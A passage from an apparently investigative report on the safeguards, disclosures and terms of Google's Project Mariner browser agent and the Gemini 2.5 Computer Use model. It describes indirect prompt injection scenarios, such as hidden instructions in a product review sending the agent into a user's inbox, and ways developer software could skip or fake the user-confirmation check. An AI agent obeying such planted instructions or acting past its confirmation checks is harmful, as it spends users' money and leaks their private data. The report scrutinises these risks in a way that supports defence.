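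The researchers also acknowledged that they could not quantify protection against new families of attack, because they had trained and tested with the same ones. Each test attack needed only one extra tool call, whereas a real attack might chain several. Most of the work was in English, and nearly all of it used text. They concluded that this kind of training should never be a deployed model's only protection.

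### Whether the evidence covers Mariner

The white paper doesn't mention Mariner or test an agent that operates a browser from screenshots. It does name web pages among the places where attackers can hide instructions, but its detailed results come from the email and calendar tools. The set of 1,799 prompts covers five other tools, which the paper doesn't name.

A browser agent could do better or worse than these figures. An attacker trying to steal a passport number might need Mariner to open a site, find a form, type in the number and submit it. The attack could fail at any of those steps, and a user who was watching could interrupt. But Mariner might visit dozens of pages in a single task, any of which could contain an attack, while the email assistant reads one hostile message. Mariner would also receive the attacker's instructions partly as an image, and the researchers left attacks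 through images to future work. Google later gave developers an optional screenshot scan, which suggests it thought screenshots needed a separate defence.

The model may have been different as well. Konzelmann told Sequoia Capital that Mariner used an "action-tuned" version of a recent Gemini model, meaning one trained further to operate websites. That training could have strengthened or weakened its resistance to injected instructions. Konzelmann did not say whether Mariner was based on Flash or Pro, or on Gemini 2.5 at all.

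Google's next publication on the subject, *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (June 2025), described several protections around the model, of the kind the white paper recommends. It didn't settle the matter, because Mariner was outside its scope. Its stated subject was the Gemini app and Gemini in Workspace, Google's office software.

The phrase "most secure model family to date" is therefore believable but narrow. It compares Gemini 2.5 only with earlier Gemini models. The published tests support that comparison, even though the best attack in one test still succeeded 94.6% of the time. The phrase does not cover other companies' models or the security of products built on Gemini.

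In a footnote, the researchers said their full evaluation also includes attacks that trigger financial transactions, which they left out of the paper for brevity. They considered the published results representative, which may be true for an assistant that calls tools. But the results on payments would have been more useful than those on calendar events for an agent that Google was advertising as able to buy things.

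## What the help page told paying subscribers

Google put its frankest warning about Mariner at the bottom of the help page, below the instructions for sharing tasks and sending feedback. It told subscribers that its safeguards might fail and advised them to watch the agent closely when a mistake would matter. The launch posts included no similar warning.

It isn't clear when subscribers could first read the warning. The earliest copy found dates from 9 March 2026, eight weeks before the shutdown. Some of the features it describes are older. The Chrome Web Store listing for Mariner's companion extension, last updated on 7 October 2025, mentions alerts for tasks that need attention. TestingCatalog's *Google expands Project Mariner access to more Ultra subscribers* describes frequent confirmation prompts when Google was still letting more subscribers in. So the safeguards were probably working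 months before March, but Google could have added the warning about them at any point.

### Three safeguards and a cancel button

The first safeguard was user confirmation. Google wrote that for some tasks with significant consequences, Mariner "aims to request your explicit review and confirmation" before completing the action. Its examples were accepting terms of service and finalising a financial transaction. In December 2024 Google had given only purchases as an example, so the help page was slightly more informative, but subscribers still couldn't tell whether Mariner would ask before sending an email or deleting a file.

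The second safeguard, which Google called "prohibited task recognition", was supposed to make Mariner refuse some requests that were harmful or outside its intended purpose, including some that broke Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). The policy's first rule forbids dangerous and illegal activities, such as generating or distributing content that facilitates violent extremism or self-harm. A safeguard like this mostly protects other people from the user and does little for a subscriber whose innocent request leads to a bad result.

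The third, take-over mode, dealt with sensitive information. When Mariner reached certain websites, or needed a password or payment details, it "may pause" and ask the user to take control of the browser and type the details. The user therefore didn't have to include the password in the written request, and the model didn't have to enter it. But the browser ran on a virtual machine, so the password still had to reach a remote computer.

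All three depended on Mariner, or software around it, detecting the situation, but a subscriber could press the "pause", "cancel" or "take over" button at any time, for any reason. That makes the buttons the most dependable controls Google described. Somebody still has to notice the problem in time, though, and cancelling a task after Mariner has paid for something doesn't return the money.

Google then warned that the safeguards "may not always function as anticipated". For example, it said, Mariner might not ask for confirmation or might not recognise a prohibited task. Google told users that the safeguards were "supplementary measures" and no substitute for "active oversight", which made the user's own attention the main protection.

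### Booking a flight to Singapore

The sample request on the help page is "Book me a flight from SF to Singapore next Friday on Google Flights". Booking a flight is riskier than searching for one, because a user who is only searching can ignore a bad suggestion. Google did not explain on the page how its safeguards would apply to this request, but its general descriptions of them can be matched to the steps of an ordinary booking.

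| Step | What Mariner should do, according to Google | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the request | No specific safeguard | Mariner picks the wrong Friday |
| Choose a flight | No specific safeguard | The fare excludes baggage, or the layover is too short |
| Sign in to a booking site | Hand over control for the password | Mariner can use the account once the user hands control back |
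| Fill in the passenger's details | Unclear, since Google's examples of sensitive information are passwords and payment details | Mariner misspells a name |
| Accept the conditions | Ask the user | Mariner doesn't ask, or the user approves without reading |
| Enter a card number | Hand over control | The site already has a saved card, so nobody needs to type one |
| Pay | Ask the user | Mariner doesn't ask |

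Google's safeguards mostly apply near the end of the booking, after Mariner has made the decisions that determine whether the ticket is a good one. The request doesn't give a return date, the number of passengers, a cabin or a maximum price. Even "next Friday" is ambiguous. A user who types it on a Tuesday may mean the Friday of the following week, but Mariner might choose the one three days away. The help page explains how to answer when a task needs input, so Mariner could stop to check, but Google did not say that an ambiguous request would make it stop.

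The user can then end up with the wrong ticket even if every safeguard works as Google intended. Mariner hands over control for the password and the card number, and it asks before accepting the conditions and before paying, but the user will still buy the wrong ticket unless they check the date at the last prompt. Google did not describe what that prompt contains. The user has a decent chance of catching the error if the prompt shows the date, airports and total price, but not if it only asks for permission to complete the purchase.

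The risk is greater if the user's airline account has a saved card, as it may after an earlier purchase. With no card number to type, there is no obvious reason for take-over mode to start. The remaining safeguard is the confirmation before payment, which Google specifically warned might not appear. If it doesn't, the user has to notice Mariner's mistake without a prompt to prevent the charge.

It would help to know how often Mariner fails to ask before a purchase, because a sensible person would use it very differently if failures were common than if they were rare. Google's "may not always" is true in either case. At 1 failure in 1,000 purchases, most subscribers would never experience one. At 1 in 20, somebody who used Mariner for one purchase a week would experience two or three a year.

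### Supervising ten tasks

Google asked subscribers to supervise the agent closely only "where appropriate", and gave three examples: important tasks, websites where the user has signed in to something sensitive, and situations where an unintended action could have negative consequences. This is reasonable advice, since nobody needs to watch an agent do a low-stakes task such as making a playlist.

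But Google also promoted Mariner for the tasks that need watching. On its Ultra benefits page, as it stood on 1 May 2026, Google wrote that Mariner could help users "shop, book travel, or do personal research". Shopping and booking travel usually end in a payment. Of the three uses, only research can often be left unsupervised, and not if it involves the user's email. The page's general caveat, that experimental features may suggest "inaccurate or inappropriate responses", suits a chatbot but doesn't warn users that an agent might buy the wrong thing.

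Google gave subscribers some help keeping track of several tasks. When Mariner stopped for input, the task appeared under "Needs attention", where the user could review it and reply. Mariner then continued automatically. The companion extension also alerted the user. A February 2026 copy of its Chrome Web Store listing showed 20,000 users.

Both tools work only if Mariner pauses. They make it easier to handle ten tasks when the safeguards work, but they don't reveal the failure Google warned about. Suppose a subscriber with ten tasks running relies on the alerts, and Mariner pays for a hotel room without asking. Because it never paused, nothing would prompt it to list the task under "Needs attention" or send an alert. The subscriber may find out only when the task has ended.

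A careful subscriber could get around this by running nine research tasks in the background and watching the one that involves money. That is probably the best way to follow Google's advice, but the help page doesn't suggest it or recommend running fewer tasks at once when they are risky. Subscribers could also replay what Mariner had done to work out how something went wrong, but by then it was too late to prevent it.

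### From refusing to asking

In December 2024, Data Phoenix reported that Mariner could not accept terms of service for its user. By March 2026, Google gave accepting them as one of two examples of actions Mariner should ask about first, so it had apparently relaxed the restriction.

The change makes practical sense because airlines, hotels and shops commonly make customers accept conditions before they pay, so an agent that always refuses can't finish many of the tasks people want it for. People probably lose little protection, since most tick the box without reading the terms when they shop by themselves. But Mariner's mistakes can now do more harm, because accepting terms without asking can bind the user, while refusing too often is only annoying.

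Google had not mentioned the refusal in its announcement and may have considered it a temporary limit of the demonstration, not a promise. But anyone who had read about it in the press would have had an outdated idea of what Mariner might do, and Google's launch posts did not mention the change. The help page doesn't mention cookies, which Mariner also refused to accept in 2024, so it is unclear whether that refusal lasted.

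Google wrote on the help page that Mariner would seek confirmation "before completing the action", so by March 2026 the design was for Mariner to complete a purchase once the user approved it. The December accounts had left this unclear, though the New York Times had described an agent that could not check out. Google now wanted users to type in their card details themselves, whereas the 2024 version could fill them in once the user agreed, if Data Phoenix was right.

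### The danger Google left out

The help page doesn't mention prompt injection or malicious websites. Its phrase "unintended or potentially harmful actions" could cover an attack, but a reader new to the subject would probably take it to mean the agent making a mistake. Google had named the danger of an attack in the December 2024 announcement that Pichai introduced, so subscribers who relied on the help page learned less about it than readers of that announcement.

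Google knew about indirect prompt injection, which its Chrome security team had already called "the primary new threat facing all agentic browsers" in a post on Google's blog. It had also explained the risk clearly to consumers on the help page for Gemini Agent, an experimental feature of the Gemini app that could operate a remote browser. Google offered Gemini Agent to the same group of subscribers as Mariner. A copy of the help page, *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, survives from 11 March 2026, two days after the copy of Mariner's page.

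Both pages list nearly the same safeguards, including one called "prohibited task recognition". On the Gemini Agent page, though, Google explained that a website, email or document may contain instructions that the user can't see but the agent can. Google said the agent might then, for example, post private information on a public website or send the user's emails to an outside service. It also warned that Gemini might share information from the chat with websites it visited.

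That page is also more precise about confirmation. Google listed sending messages, changing the user's data, making purchases and submitting web forms as actions Gemini should ask about. It gave Mariner's users two examples. Google may have planned the same behaviour for both products, but it told only Gemini Agent's users that the product should ask before sending an email.

Google also didn't say on Mariner's page whether the virtual machine stayed signed in to the user's accounts after a task ended. On the Gemini Agent page, it disclosed that Gemini saved browser data between sessions, including the cookies that keep a user signed in, and explained how to delete them. A subscriber might sign in to email on Monday so that Mariner can find a furniture order, then ask it on Tuesday to compare kettles. If Monday's sign-in is still active, an instruction hidden in a kettle review might be able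 to send Mariner into the inbox. Starting each task with a clean browser would prevent this unless the user signed in again.

Knowing about injection would also change how people supervise the agent. Someone who expects only mistakes will watch the difficult or expensive steps, such as the checkout. An attack can come during a routine step, such as reading reviews, and the first sign may be that Mariner opens a site unrelated to the task. A subscriber who knew this might also avoid giving Mariner tasks that involve both a private inbox and unfamiliar websites.

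Google may have discussed all this on the responsible-use page linked at the end of the safety section, but no copy of that page has turned up. Or Google may have updated the text for Gemini Agent without going back to Mariner, whose product page was also out of date. A subscriber who read the whole help page and nothing else would not have learned that a website could give Mariner instructions.

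### Training, review and shared links

Google disclosed more about data on the help page, which partly addresses Chris Smith's complaint in BGR about not knowing what happened to users' data. By default, Google trained its generative AI models on conversations with Mariner but not on screen captures and other page content. Subscribers could change either setting at any time.

Leaving out screen captures by default was a good decision, because they are likely to contain the most sensitive material. If someone asks Mariner to find a recent order in their inbox, though, its reply will contain information from the inbox. Google did not define "conversations" on the page, and if the term includes Mariner's replies, some of what it read in private accounts could still enter the training data.

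The checkboxes also control only which data Google includes in model training. Google wrote on the page that users' "conversations and browsing data may be reviewed and used to improve Google AI", but did not say whether people or software would do the reviewing or mention a way to opt out of it. A subscriber could therefore keep screen captures out of training and still not know whether a Google employee might look at them.

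Smith had suggested that Google charge for the product instead of taking people's data in exchange. Ultra subscribers did pay, but Google still used their conversations for training unless they changed the setting. On the help page, Google didn't answer Smith's question about advertising profiles or say how long it kept any data. Subscribers could delete an ended task, but Google did not explain whether this also removed the data from its systems.

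Sharing could expose private data to many more people, because anyone with the link could open a shared task and subscribers could not restrict it to particular people. Google put a warning above the instructions telling users to make sure the playback contained nothing private. Users could turn the link off later, but that wouldn't help if somebody had already copied the information.

Take-over mode provided some protection, because the playback showed a blank screen while the user was in control. In the flight example, it would hide the card number if the user took over to type it, but not the page on screen after the user gave control back, which might contain the passenger's name and booking reference. On many airlines' websites, a surname and a booking reference are enough to open the booking.

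Sharing a task before it had finished carried a less obvious risk, because Google said the same link would automatically include the new steps if the user completed the task later. Google advised users to check for private data before sharing, but that check couldn't cover steps added afterward. A subscriber might check that the playback contained only flight times and prices, then send a friend the link while Mariner was still comparing fares. The friend could open it the next day and see the passenger details Mariner had entered since.

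### The contract behind the product

The missing information about retention, review and advertising may be in the Project Mariner Privacy Notice, but no copy has turned up. The terms are easier to trace. By 1 July 2025, six weeks after subscribers got access, Google's list of services had an entry for Mariner with three documents, though Google did not name them in that copy of the list. They were probably the same three that Google named in August 2026, including its general Terms of Service.

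The general terms matter most to someone who has lost money. In the US version that took effect on 30 July 2026, Google (2026) provides its services "as is" and makes no promise about their accuracy or reliability. It accepts liability only for breaking its own terms, and excludes indirect losses. It caps its total liability at the greater of $200 or the fees the customer paid for the relevant services in the previous 12 months. Google says these limits apply only as far as the law allows and don't cover gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

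That version took effect almost three months after Mariner closed, so different terms may have applied to its subscribers. If the terms were the same, a subscriber with the wrong ticket to Singapore would have had a weak claim. Google had promised so little about how well the service would work that it would have been hard to show it had broken its terms. The limit might have been a smaller obstacle if the whole subscription counted as fees for the relevant service, since a year of Ultra cost about $3,000 at full price.

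The same terms forbid prompt injection against Google's services, except as part of Google's safety and bug testing programmes. The rule is understandable as a defence against attackers, but a subscriber who hid an instruction on their own website to see whether Mariner would follow it might also have broken it. People who wanted to test how far they could trust the agent may have needed to go through Google.

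### A candid warning or a disclaimer

The safety section can be read as an honest warning. Google told its customers that a safeguard might not work, how it might fail, when to be careful, and which buttons to press. Companies don't always do this for a product they charge for. Someone who read the section before booking a flight would know not to walk away from the computer, and could not have learned that from the launch posts.

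The help page can also be read as an attempt to make the customer responsible for whatever went wrong. Google put the caveats under the heading "Important considerations and user responsibility". Its descriptions of the safeguards often use phrases like "aims to" and "intended to help", which commit the company to very little. If Mariner bought something without asking, Google could say that it had warned this might happen and that the user should have been watching.

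Both readings can be true, because a warning can be sincere and also useful to the company's lawyers. The second is more persuasive because the advice fits the product so badly. To follow it when booking a flight, a subscriber has to keep the live view open and watch until Mariner has paid. The subscriber can't just check in for the last step, because Mariner might not announce it. Testers used Mariner in much the same way in December 2024, before Google moved it to virtual machines so that people could do other things while it worked.

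Google could have built more of its advice into the software, for example by limiting Mariner to one task at a time in signed-in accounts, or by pausing those tasks whenever the user closed the live view. Both rules would have inconvenienced subscribers, but they would have protected people who never scrolled to the bottom of the help page.

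## October 2025: the safety documents for the Gemini API release

On 7 October 2025, Google released a public preview of Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model that software developers could use to build their own browser agents. It also published a blog post, a model card and technical documentation. Google told developers much more about how the safeguards worked than it had told Mariner's subscribers, but it left developers to build some of the most important safeguards themselves.

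### One sentence about Mariner

In the release post, Google DeepMind wrote that versions of the model had "been powering Project Mariner", along with a tool for testing apps and some features of AI Mode. It did not mention Mariner in the model card. A subscriber looking for information about the model behind Mariner would have had to find that sentence in a post for programmers and then follow a link.

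The model card appeared 140 days after paying subscribers got access to Mariner and 300 days after the first trusted testers did. It is the earliest model card found for a model trained for the kind of tasks Mariner performs.

Google DeepMind did not say when Mariner began to use the model, or how the versions differed. In the card, it traced the model to the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google opened Mariner to subscribers in May, so they probably started with an older model. The card may therefore describe the model Mariner used in October well but the one it used at launch poorly.

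By October, Mariner had evidently used a version of Pro, which Google had found less resilient to injected instructions than Flash. The extra training for computer use may have raised or lowered that version's resilience.

### From the proposed click to the next screenshot

The earliest copy of the developer documentation found for this report is an Indonesian translation, Google's *Penggunaan Komputer*, from 17 November 2025, 41 days after the release. A copy of Google's guide for Vertex AI customers from 12 December 2025 and an English copy of the developer documentation from 13 May 2026 both describe the same process in almost the same steps. The process probably changed little during the preview, although Google may have edited the wording.

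| Step | Who does it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Developer's software | Sends the user's goal and a screenshot to Google |
| Proposed action | Google's model | Picks an action, such as a click at a certain point |
| Safety check | Google's per-step safety service | Assesses the action before anything happens in the browser |
| Safety decision | Google's API | Returns the action, marked if it needs confirmation |
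| Confirmation | Developer's software and the end user | The software asks, and the user agrees or refuses |
| Execution | Developer's software | Clicks, types or scrolls |
| New screenshot | Developer's software | Captures the result and sends it to the model with the page's address |

The per-step safety service is a system outside the model that checks each proposed action before the developer's software executes it. In December 2024 Google had not explained whether Mariner's confirmations came from separate software or from the model's own training. For the developer release, at least, Google DeepMind used both. It trained the model to recognise high-stakes actions and ran a separate monitoring system that could require confirmation or block an action.

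The separate service may detect a payment even if a hidden instruction has misled the model. But Google DeepMind did not explain what information the service receives or how it decides. If it processes the same page as the model, the same hidden instruction might mislead both.

Developers also had little way to notice when the service missed a dangerous action. Google explained that an allowed action may arrive with no safety decision attached, and the developer's software can then proceed. A missed dangerous action therefore looks the same to the developer as a safe one.

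### A click that needs permission

Google's worked example involves a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to tell people from bots. The agent is trying to use Google when it reaches a page with a warning about unusual traffic and a checkbox labelled "I'm not a robot". The model proposes clicking the box. The API returns the proposal with a short explanation for the user and a decision that the click requires confirmation.

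From there, Google left the work to the developer's software, which has to:

1. notice the decision and hold the click;
2. show the user the explanation and ask whether to proceed;
3. work out where to click if the user agrees;
4. click, take a new screenshot and send it to Google with a field acknowledging the safety decision.

The model gives click positions on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, whatever the size of the screen, so the developer's software has to convert them to pixels. In the example, the model proposes a click at 60 across and 100 down. On a screen of 1,440 by 900 pixels, the size Google recommends, that is about 86 pixels from the left and 90 from the top. If the developer gets the conversion wrong, the software will click in the wrong place, even though the safety service approved the right click.

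If the user refuses, the software must not click. It can end the task or send the model some other feedback.

The example has a flaw that would matter more in a purchase. Google's sample code displays the explanation, followed by "Do you wish to proceed?" The explanation contains a request for the user to complete the CAPTCHA, but if the user answers "yes", the software performs the model's click. A user could easily misunderstand who is supposed to tick the box. For the flight to Singapore, the sample code would show only the explanation, which might omit the date or price, so a good developer would show more.

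### How a developer could skip the question

According to Google, the terms of service forbid developers to bypass a request for human confirmation. But Google's servers don't control the browser, so they can't stop the developer's software from clicking without that confirmation.

The first complete agent program in the documentation reuses earlier code that carries out every proposed action and ignores safety decisions. The code for asking the user comes later, under a heading on safety, so a developer who copied only the first program could accidentally build an agent that never asks.

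Google's API catches this omission, but too late to prevent the action. A developer posting as anant-acog reported an error message saying that a safety decision on a click "must be acknowledged in the corresponding function response". The software sends that response after it has acted, so a program with this omission clicks before it receives the error. This does no harm if the click was on a CAPTCHA, but if it bought a non-refundable ticket, the money has already been spent.

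The report by anant-acog describes the opposite problem, in which the safeguard stopped a task the developer had approved. The developer was using one of Google's ready-made samples and had clicked "Yes" at the confirmation prompt, but the sample apparently failed to pass the answer on.

The acknowledgement is also easy to fake, because it is a field that the developer's software can set to "true" without asking anyone. The API can detect a missing field, but not whether a person ever saw the question. The contract is the only obstacle for dishonest developers, and it doesn't help customers who don't know it exists.

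Google's documents disagree on who must confirm. In the documentation it is the end user, but in the model card Google DeepMind wrote that confirmation could come from "a developer or user". The looser wording makes sense when a developer is testing a website and no one else is involved. In a shopping agent, it could allow the company that built the agent to approve a purchase with the customer's money. Developers who followed the documentation would have avoided this.

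Other software around the model can undermine the safeguard too. Google suggested that developers try the model in a demonstration run by Browserbase, a company that provides browsers for AI agents. When the software developer Simon Willison (2025) tried it on release day, Browserbase's own system solved a Google CAPTCHA while Gemini was still processing the task. Willison at first credited Gemini, then corrected himself. That same day, Google DeepMind had given bypassing CAPTCHAs as an example of what its controls help prevent. The controls may have worked as intended in Willison's test, but they covered only the actions the model proposed.

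### The preview warning

Google warned developers in the English documentation of 13 May 2026 that computer use might be "prone to errors and security vulnerabilities". It advised them to supervise important tasks closely and to avoid computer use for critical decisions, sensitive data, and actions where a serious error could not be corrected.

Developers may not have seen this warning in October. The Indonesian copy from November doesn't include it, but the warning is in a separate notice box, which can disappear when someone saves the page. The earliest copy found with the warning is from May, nine days after Mariner closed. That copy still described computer use as a preview and offered the October model.

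The advice fits badly with what Google was selling to subscribers. A developer who followed it strictly would not have built an agent that searches an inbox for a furniture order or books a non-refundable flight.

Subscribers had at least as much reason as developers to know that Google considered the technology unsuitable for sensitive data. Google based its warning to developers on weaknesses in the capability itself, and Mariner used versions of the same model. Mariner's confirmation, take-over mode and live view could reduce those weaknesses but not remove them. Google could fairly defend giving developers a stricter warning, because a developer's first attempt might have none of these safeguards.

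### Sandboxes, allowlists and logs

Most of Google's advice on building an agent was already in the November copy. Google told developers to run the agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the agent can reach, such as a virtual machine, a container or a separate browser profile with few permissions. Like Mariner's virtual machines, a sandbox does little to protect accounts the user signs in to inside it.

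Google also recommended controlling which sites the agent may visit, using either a blocklist of forbidden sites or an allowlist, which excludes every site not on it. Google called the allowlist more secure. Suppose the shopping agent in the kettle example can open only three shops' websites. A planted review may still lead the model to look for the shopper's email, but the software will block the email site. This is one of the strongest measures on Google's list because it works even if the model has been completely fooled.

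An allowlist suits an agent with a narrow job. Mariner was meant to work on almost any site, so a short fixed list would have defeated its purpose. Google could have let users choose the permitted sites for each task, but the safeguards it described to subscribers did not include this option.

Some of the other advice was weaker against this attack. Google told developers to clean up text that users put into prompts, but said this did not replace a secure environment. An instruction in a kettle review reaches the model through a screenshot, so cleaning the shopper's request would not remove it. Google also recommended software that checks the agent's inputs and outputs for injections. Google later offered its own screenshot scan, which was off by default in June 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool*.

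Google told developers to start each task from a clean, known state where possible. It said this was because unexpected pop-ups and layout changes can confuse the model, but a clean browser would also remove sign-ins left over from earlier tasks.

Finally, it recommended detailed logs of prompts, screenshots, proposed actions, safety responses and the actions the software carried out. After a wrong purchase, the log would show whether the model had proposed it, the service had flagged it or anyone had approved it. The log would also contain screenshots of the user's private pages. Google gave no advice with this recommendation on how long to keep the screenshots or whether to tell the people in them. Mariner's subscribers could look for Google's data settings, but a developer's customers would depend on whatever the developer offered.

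### Rules for when to ask

The documentation includes a long set of sample rules that developers could give the model. The rules tell it to stop and ask before eight kinds of action:

- accepting terms, privacy policies or cookies;
- dealing with a CAPTCHA;
- buying something or moving money;
- sending a message or posting online;
- opening or changing sensitive records;
- downloading or sharing files;
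- using saved passwords or browsing history;
- logging in to an account or impersonating someone.

Under the rules, the model fills in the whole form and stops just before the final button. This timing is sensible because the user can check the completed form before agreeing. Someone booking a flight, for example, would see the chosen date and price on the page.

However, the model's typing action presses Enter afterward by default, which submits the form on many websites. If the model doesn't turn this off for the last field, it may submit the form before reaching the button where it was supposed to stop. The safety service might catch the mistake, but the documentation doesn't cover this case.

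The sample rules were optional. They reach the model as written instructions, so it has to follow them even when a malicious page contains conflicting instructions. Google DeepMind trained the model to follow a developer's instructions about confirmation, which should help, but did not report how reliably the model does so.

A list like this would still have been useful to subscribers. The table compares what Google told them on Mariner's help page of 9 March 2026 with what it told developers.

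| Subject | Mariner's subscribers | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions on websites | Nothing | A warning about untrusted content, with defences |
| When the agent should ask | Two examples | Eight kinds of action in the sample rules |
| Lawful tasks to avoid | None, though some need close watching | Critical decisions, sensitive data, uncorrectable errors |
| Clean browser for each task | Nothing | Recommended where possible |
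| Failure to ask for confirmation | An explicit warning | No explicit warning |

The last row shows that Google told subscribers more than developers on this point. It told developers only that an unmarked action "is considered safe", and in the release post Google DeepMind urged them to test their systems thoroughly before launch. Developers could infer that the service makes mistakes, but Google should have said so, because developers could add another check.

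### Three lists of three risks

Google divided the dangers of computer use into three in each of its main documents, but the three were not the same.

| Release post | Model card | Developer documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse by users | Deliberate misuse of the model, for example by prompt injection | Untrusted content and scams |
| Unexpected behaviour by the model | Unintended failures during harmless use | Occasional unintended actions |
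| Prompt injections and scams on the web | Release of sensitive or harmful information | Violations of Google's policies |

In the post, Google DeepMind wrote that it had trained the model to address "these three key risks" and referred readers to the card, which it called a "System Card", for a description. The card describes a different set of risks. The credits of a second technical document from that day also mention a "System Card", so this may have been the card's working title. No separate system card has turned up.

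The lists overlap a good deal, and all of them cover mistakes and hostile web pages, but the post and the card treat misuse differently. The post lists a user who employs the agent for fraud separately from a website that attacks an innocent user. In the card, Google DeepMind put prompt injection under deliberate misuse and gave no example of a dishonest user. The two dangers need different defences, since refusing harmful requests does not protect an innocent user from a hostile website.

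The third risk in the card is the release of harmful information, which includes hateful or illegal content and personal data. The same risk could appear in almost any chatbot's card. A browser agent can leak personal data, but Google DeepMind did not explain in the card how operating websites changes this risk.

The documentation has the most useful description of an attack. In Google's example, a user wants to buy a Pixel phone, and the agent comes across a scam offering a free one for completing a survey. Google acknowledged some chance that the model would complete the survey. An estimate of that chance would have made the disclosure more informative.

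### What the model card reports about safety

Google DeepMind described more safeguards in the card than in the release post. The monitoring system was meant to prevent actions that Google's policies forbid, require confirmation for high-stakes ones, and block sites known to carry illegal or dangerous content. The high-stakes actions included payments, access to health or financial records, sending communications, and changing files. If Mariner had the same system, subscribers could partly infer from the card whether it would ask before sending an email.

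Blocking known sites helps against established scams, but not against new sites or the kettle review, which appears on an honest shop's website.

Google DeepMind also named four kinds of safety testing and review. It ran automated and human evaluations during and after training. Specialist teams attacked the model to find weaknesses, evaluators independent of the development team ran assurance tests, and Google held ethics and safety reviews before release. Google identified the testers more clearly than it had in the December 2024 announcement. The testers it identified worked inside Google, and it mentioned no outside safety testers.

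Google DeepMind introduced one passage by writing that results from some of its internal safety evaluations were "listed below". The text below contains the three risks and the mitigations but no results, such as an attack success rate, a figure for missed confirmations or a count of harmful mistakes. Google DeepMind may have intended to include results and removed them, or it may have copied the sentence from a template.

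For the rest, Google DeepMind relied on the ethics and safety evaluations it had reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is reasonable for some purposes. If Pro refuses to write instructions for a violent crime, a model built from it will probably refuse too, and repeating every test would be wasteful.

Relying on earlier tests is less reasonable for the risks that come from operating a browser. Google's published prompt injection tests had not covered screenshots or a model with this extra training, so only tests of this model in a browser could show how well it resists hidden instructions. Google may well have run such tests, since it said it had done extra work on these risks, but the card did not show how the model performed.

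### Careful figures for ability

The card does report how well the model performs tasks. It compares the model with models from Anthropic and OpenAI on four benchmarks, but gives Gemini scores on only three. The fourth, OSWorld, tests control of a desktop computer, which the model did not yet support.

On Online-Mind2Web, a test for web agents, the model completed 69.0% of the tasks, compared with 61.3% for OpenAI's Operator. It scored 88.9% on WebVoyager, compared with 87.0% for OpenAI's model, and 69.7% on AndroidWorld, which uses a simulated phone. The company Browserbase also ran the two web tests, under the same conditions for every model. Gemini still came first, but its scores were lower, at 65.7% on Online-Mind2Web and 79.9% on WebVoyager.

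A separate document, *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025), explains the tests. Google DeepMind removed 84 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks because they were no longer possible, and moved old dates into the future. Three people judged each attempt, and the majority verdict counted. The organisers of Online-Mind2Web then independently checked the results on their test. Google DeepMind warned that WebVoyager scores reported by different companies are hard to compare, which is a good reason to prefer Browserbase's figures.

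This is careful work, and far better than the bare 83.5% Google had published for Mariner ten months earlier. It also shows that Google DeepMind could have tested safety by putting hidden instructions on some of the pages, having three people judge whether the agent followed them, and asking an outside group to check the results. It asked its judges only whether the agent had followed the user's instructions, completed the task and given a correct answer.

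### The frontier safety exemption

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google DeepMind's policy for assessing whether its models reach capabilities that could cause severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in the card that the computer use model was not in scope for an assessment because developers could use the model only through the computer use tool, which limited its capabilities to controlling browsers and mobile interfaces.

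This argument has some merit. A developer who wanted dangerous technical advice could get it more easily from an ordinary chatbot. The model also failed almost a third of the tasks on Online-Mind2Web, so it was unlikely to be able to run a complicated criminal operation by itself.

But the stated reason rests on a confusion between the tool the model uses and what it can do with that tool. People use browsers to manage bank accounts, company servers and access to other people's data. An agent that can only click and type in a browser can still reach all of these if someone signs it in. Google DeepMind recognised this in the release post, where its examples of high-risk actions included compromising security and controlling medical devices.

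The tool was also less restrictive than the reason suggests, because Google let developers add their own functions. For the AndroidWorld test, Google DeepMind added functions to open an app, press and hold, and return to the home screen. Those are ordinary interface controls, so they fit the tool's description. But the documentation sets no obvious limit on what a custom function may do, so a developer could presumably write one that runs a program or sends a file.

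The model can return text as well as click, according to the documentation. One of Google's sample tasks asks it to find three smart fridges and write a list with descriptions and prices. The model can evidently still write about what it knows when it has the tool, and an assessment could establish how far it would do so on dangerous subjects.

Google DeepMind could have made a better argument by saying that the model was a modest variation on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reporting its conclusions about Pro, and explaining why the extra training did not change them. This would have taken a few sentences, and readers could have checked the reasoning. A low success rate on web tasks would also have been useful evidence in such an assessment, but it does not justify skipping one.

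The exemption probably made little difference to Mariner's subscribers, who worried mainly about a wrong purchase or a leaked email. It mattered more as a precedent for later models. By June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen*, Google had built computer use into a general model that could also run code and search the web. Google could therefore no longer rely on the model being confined to a single tool.

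## What outside reviewers found and what rival developers published

Few outsiders checked what Google had disclosed about Mariner. The most systematic attempt was the AI Agent Index, in which university researchers record what developers have made public about their agents. Mariner has an entry in the first edition but not in the second. No independent security test of Mariner has turned up, so the best comparison is with what OpenAI and Anthropic published about similar agents.

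### The entry in the first AI Agent Index

Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, documented 67 agents as they stood on 31 December 2024. They filled in 33 fields for each agent, including its tools, intended uses and safety tests. They took the information from public sources and asked developers to correct a draft; 36% replied, with or without corrections. They normally included only agents that people could already use, but made exceptions for a few unreleased ones from leading companies, including Mariner.

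The table sets the AI Agent Index entry beside what Google had said publicly by the end of 2024.

| Subject | Entry | What Google had said |
|---|---|---|
| Controls and guardrails | Unknown | Mariner worked only in the active tab and asked for final confirmation before certain sensitive actions |
| Monitoring and shutdown | Unknown | Users could watch and pause Mariner |
| Safety evaluations by the developer | None | Evaluations were under way, with no results given |
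| External red teaming | None | Google was working with outside experts, with no findings given |
| Restrictions on customers | Waiting list | Only trusted testers had access |

The "unknown" for guardrails is wrong. Casper and colleagues used that word where no information was available, but Google had announced both safeguards 20 days before their cut-off date. The entry cites Mariner's product page, so the researchers may have relied on it and missed the announcement. A corrected entry would still have contained little information, because Google had described the two safeguards without showing how well they worked.

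The "unknown" for shutdown is easier to defend. The field covers ways to shut an agent down if someone sees it behaving harmfully. A user's pause button is one way, but the researchers may have been looking for a way for Google itself to shut the agent down, and Google had not described one.

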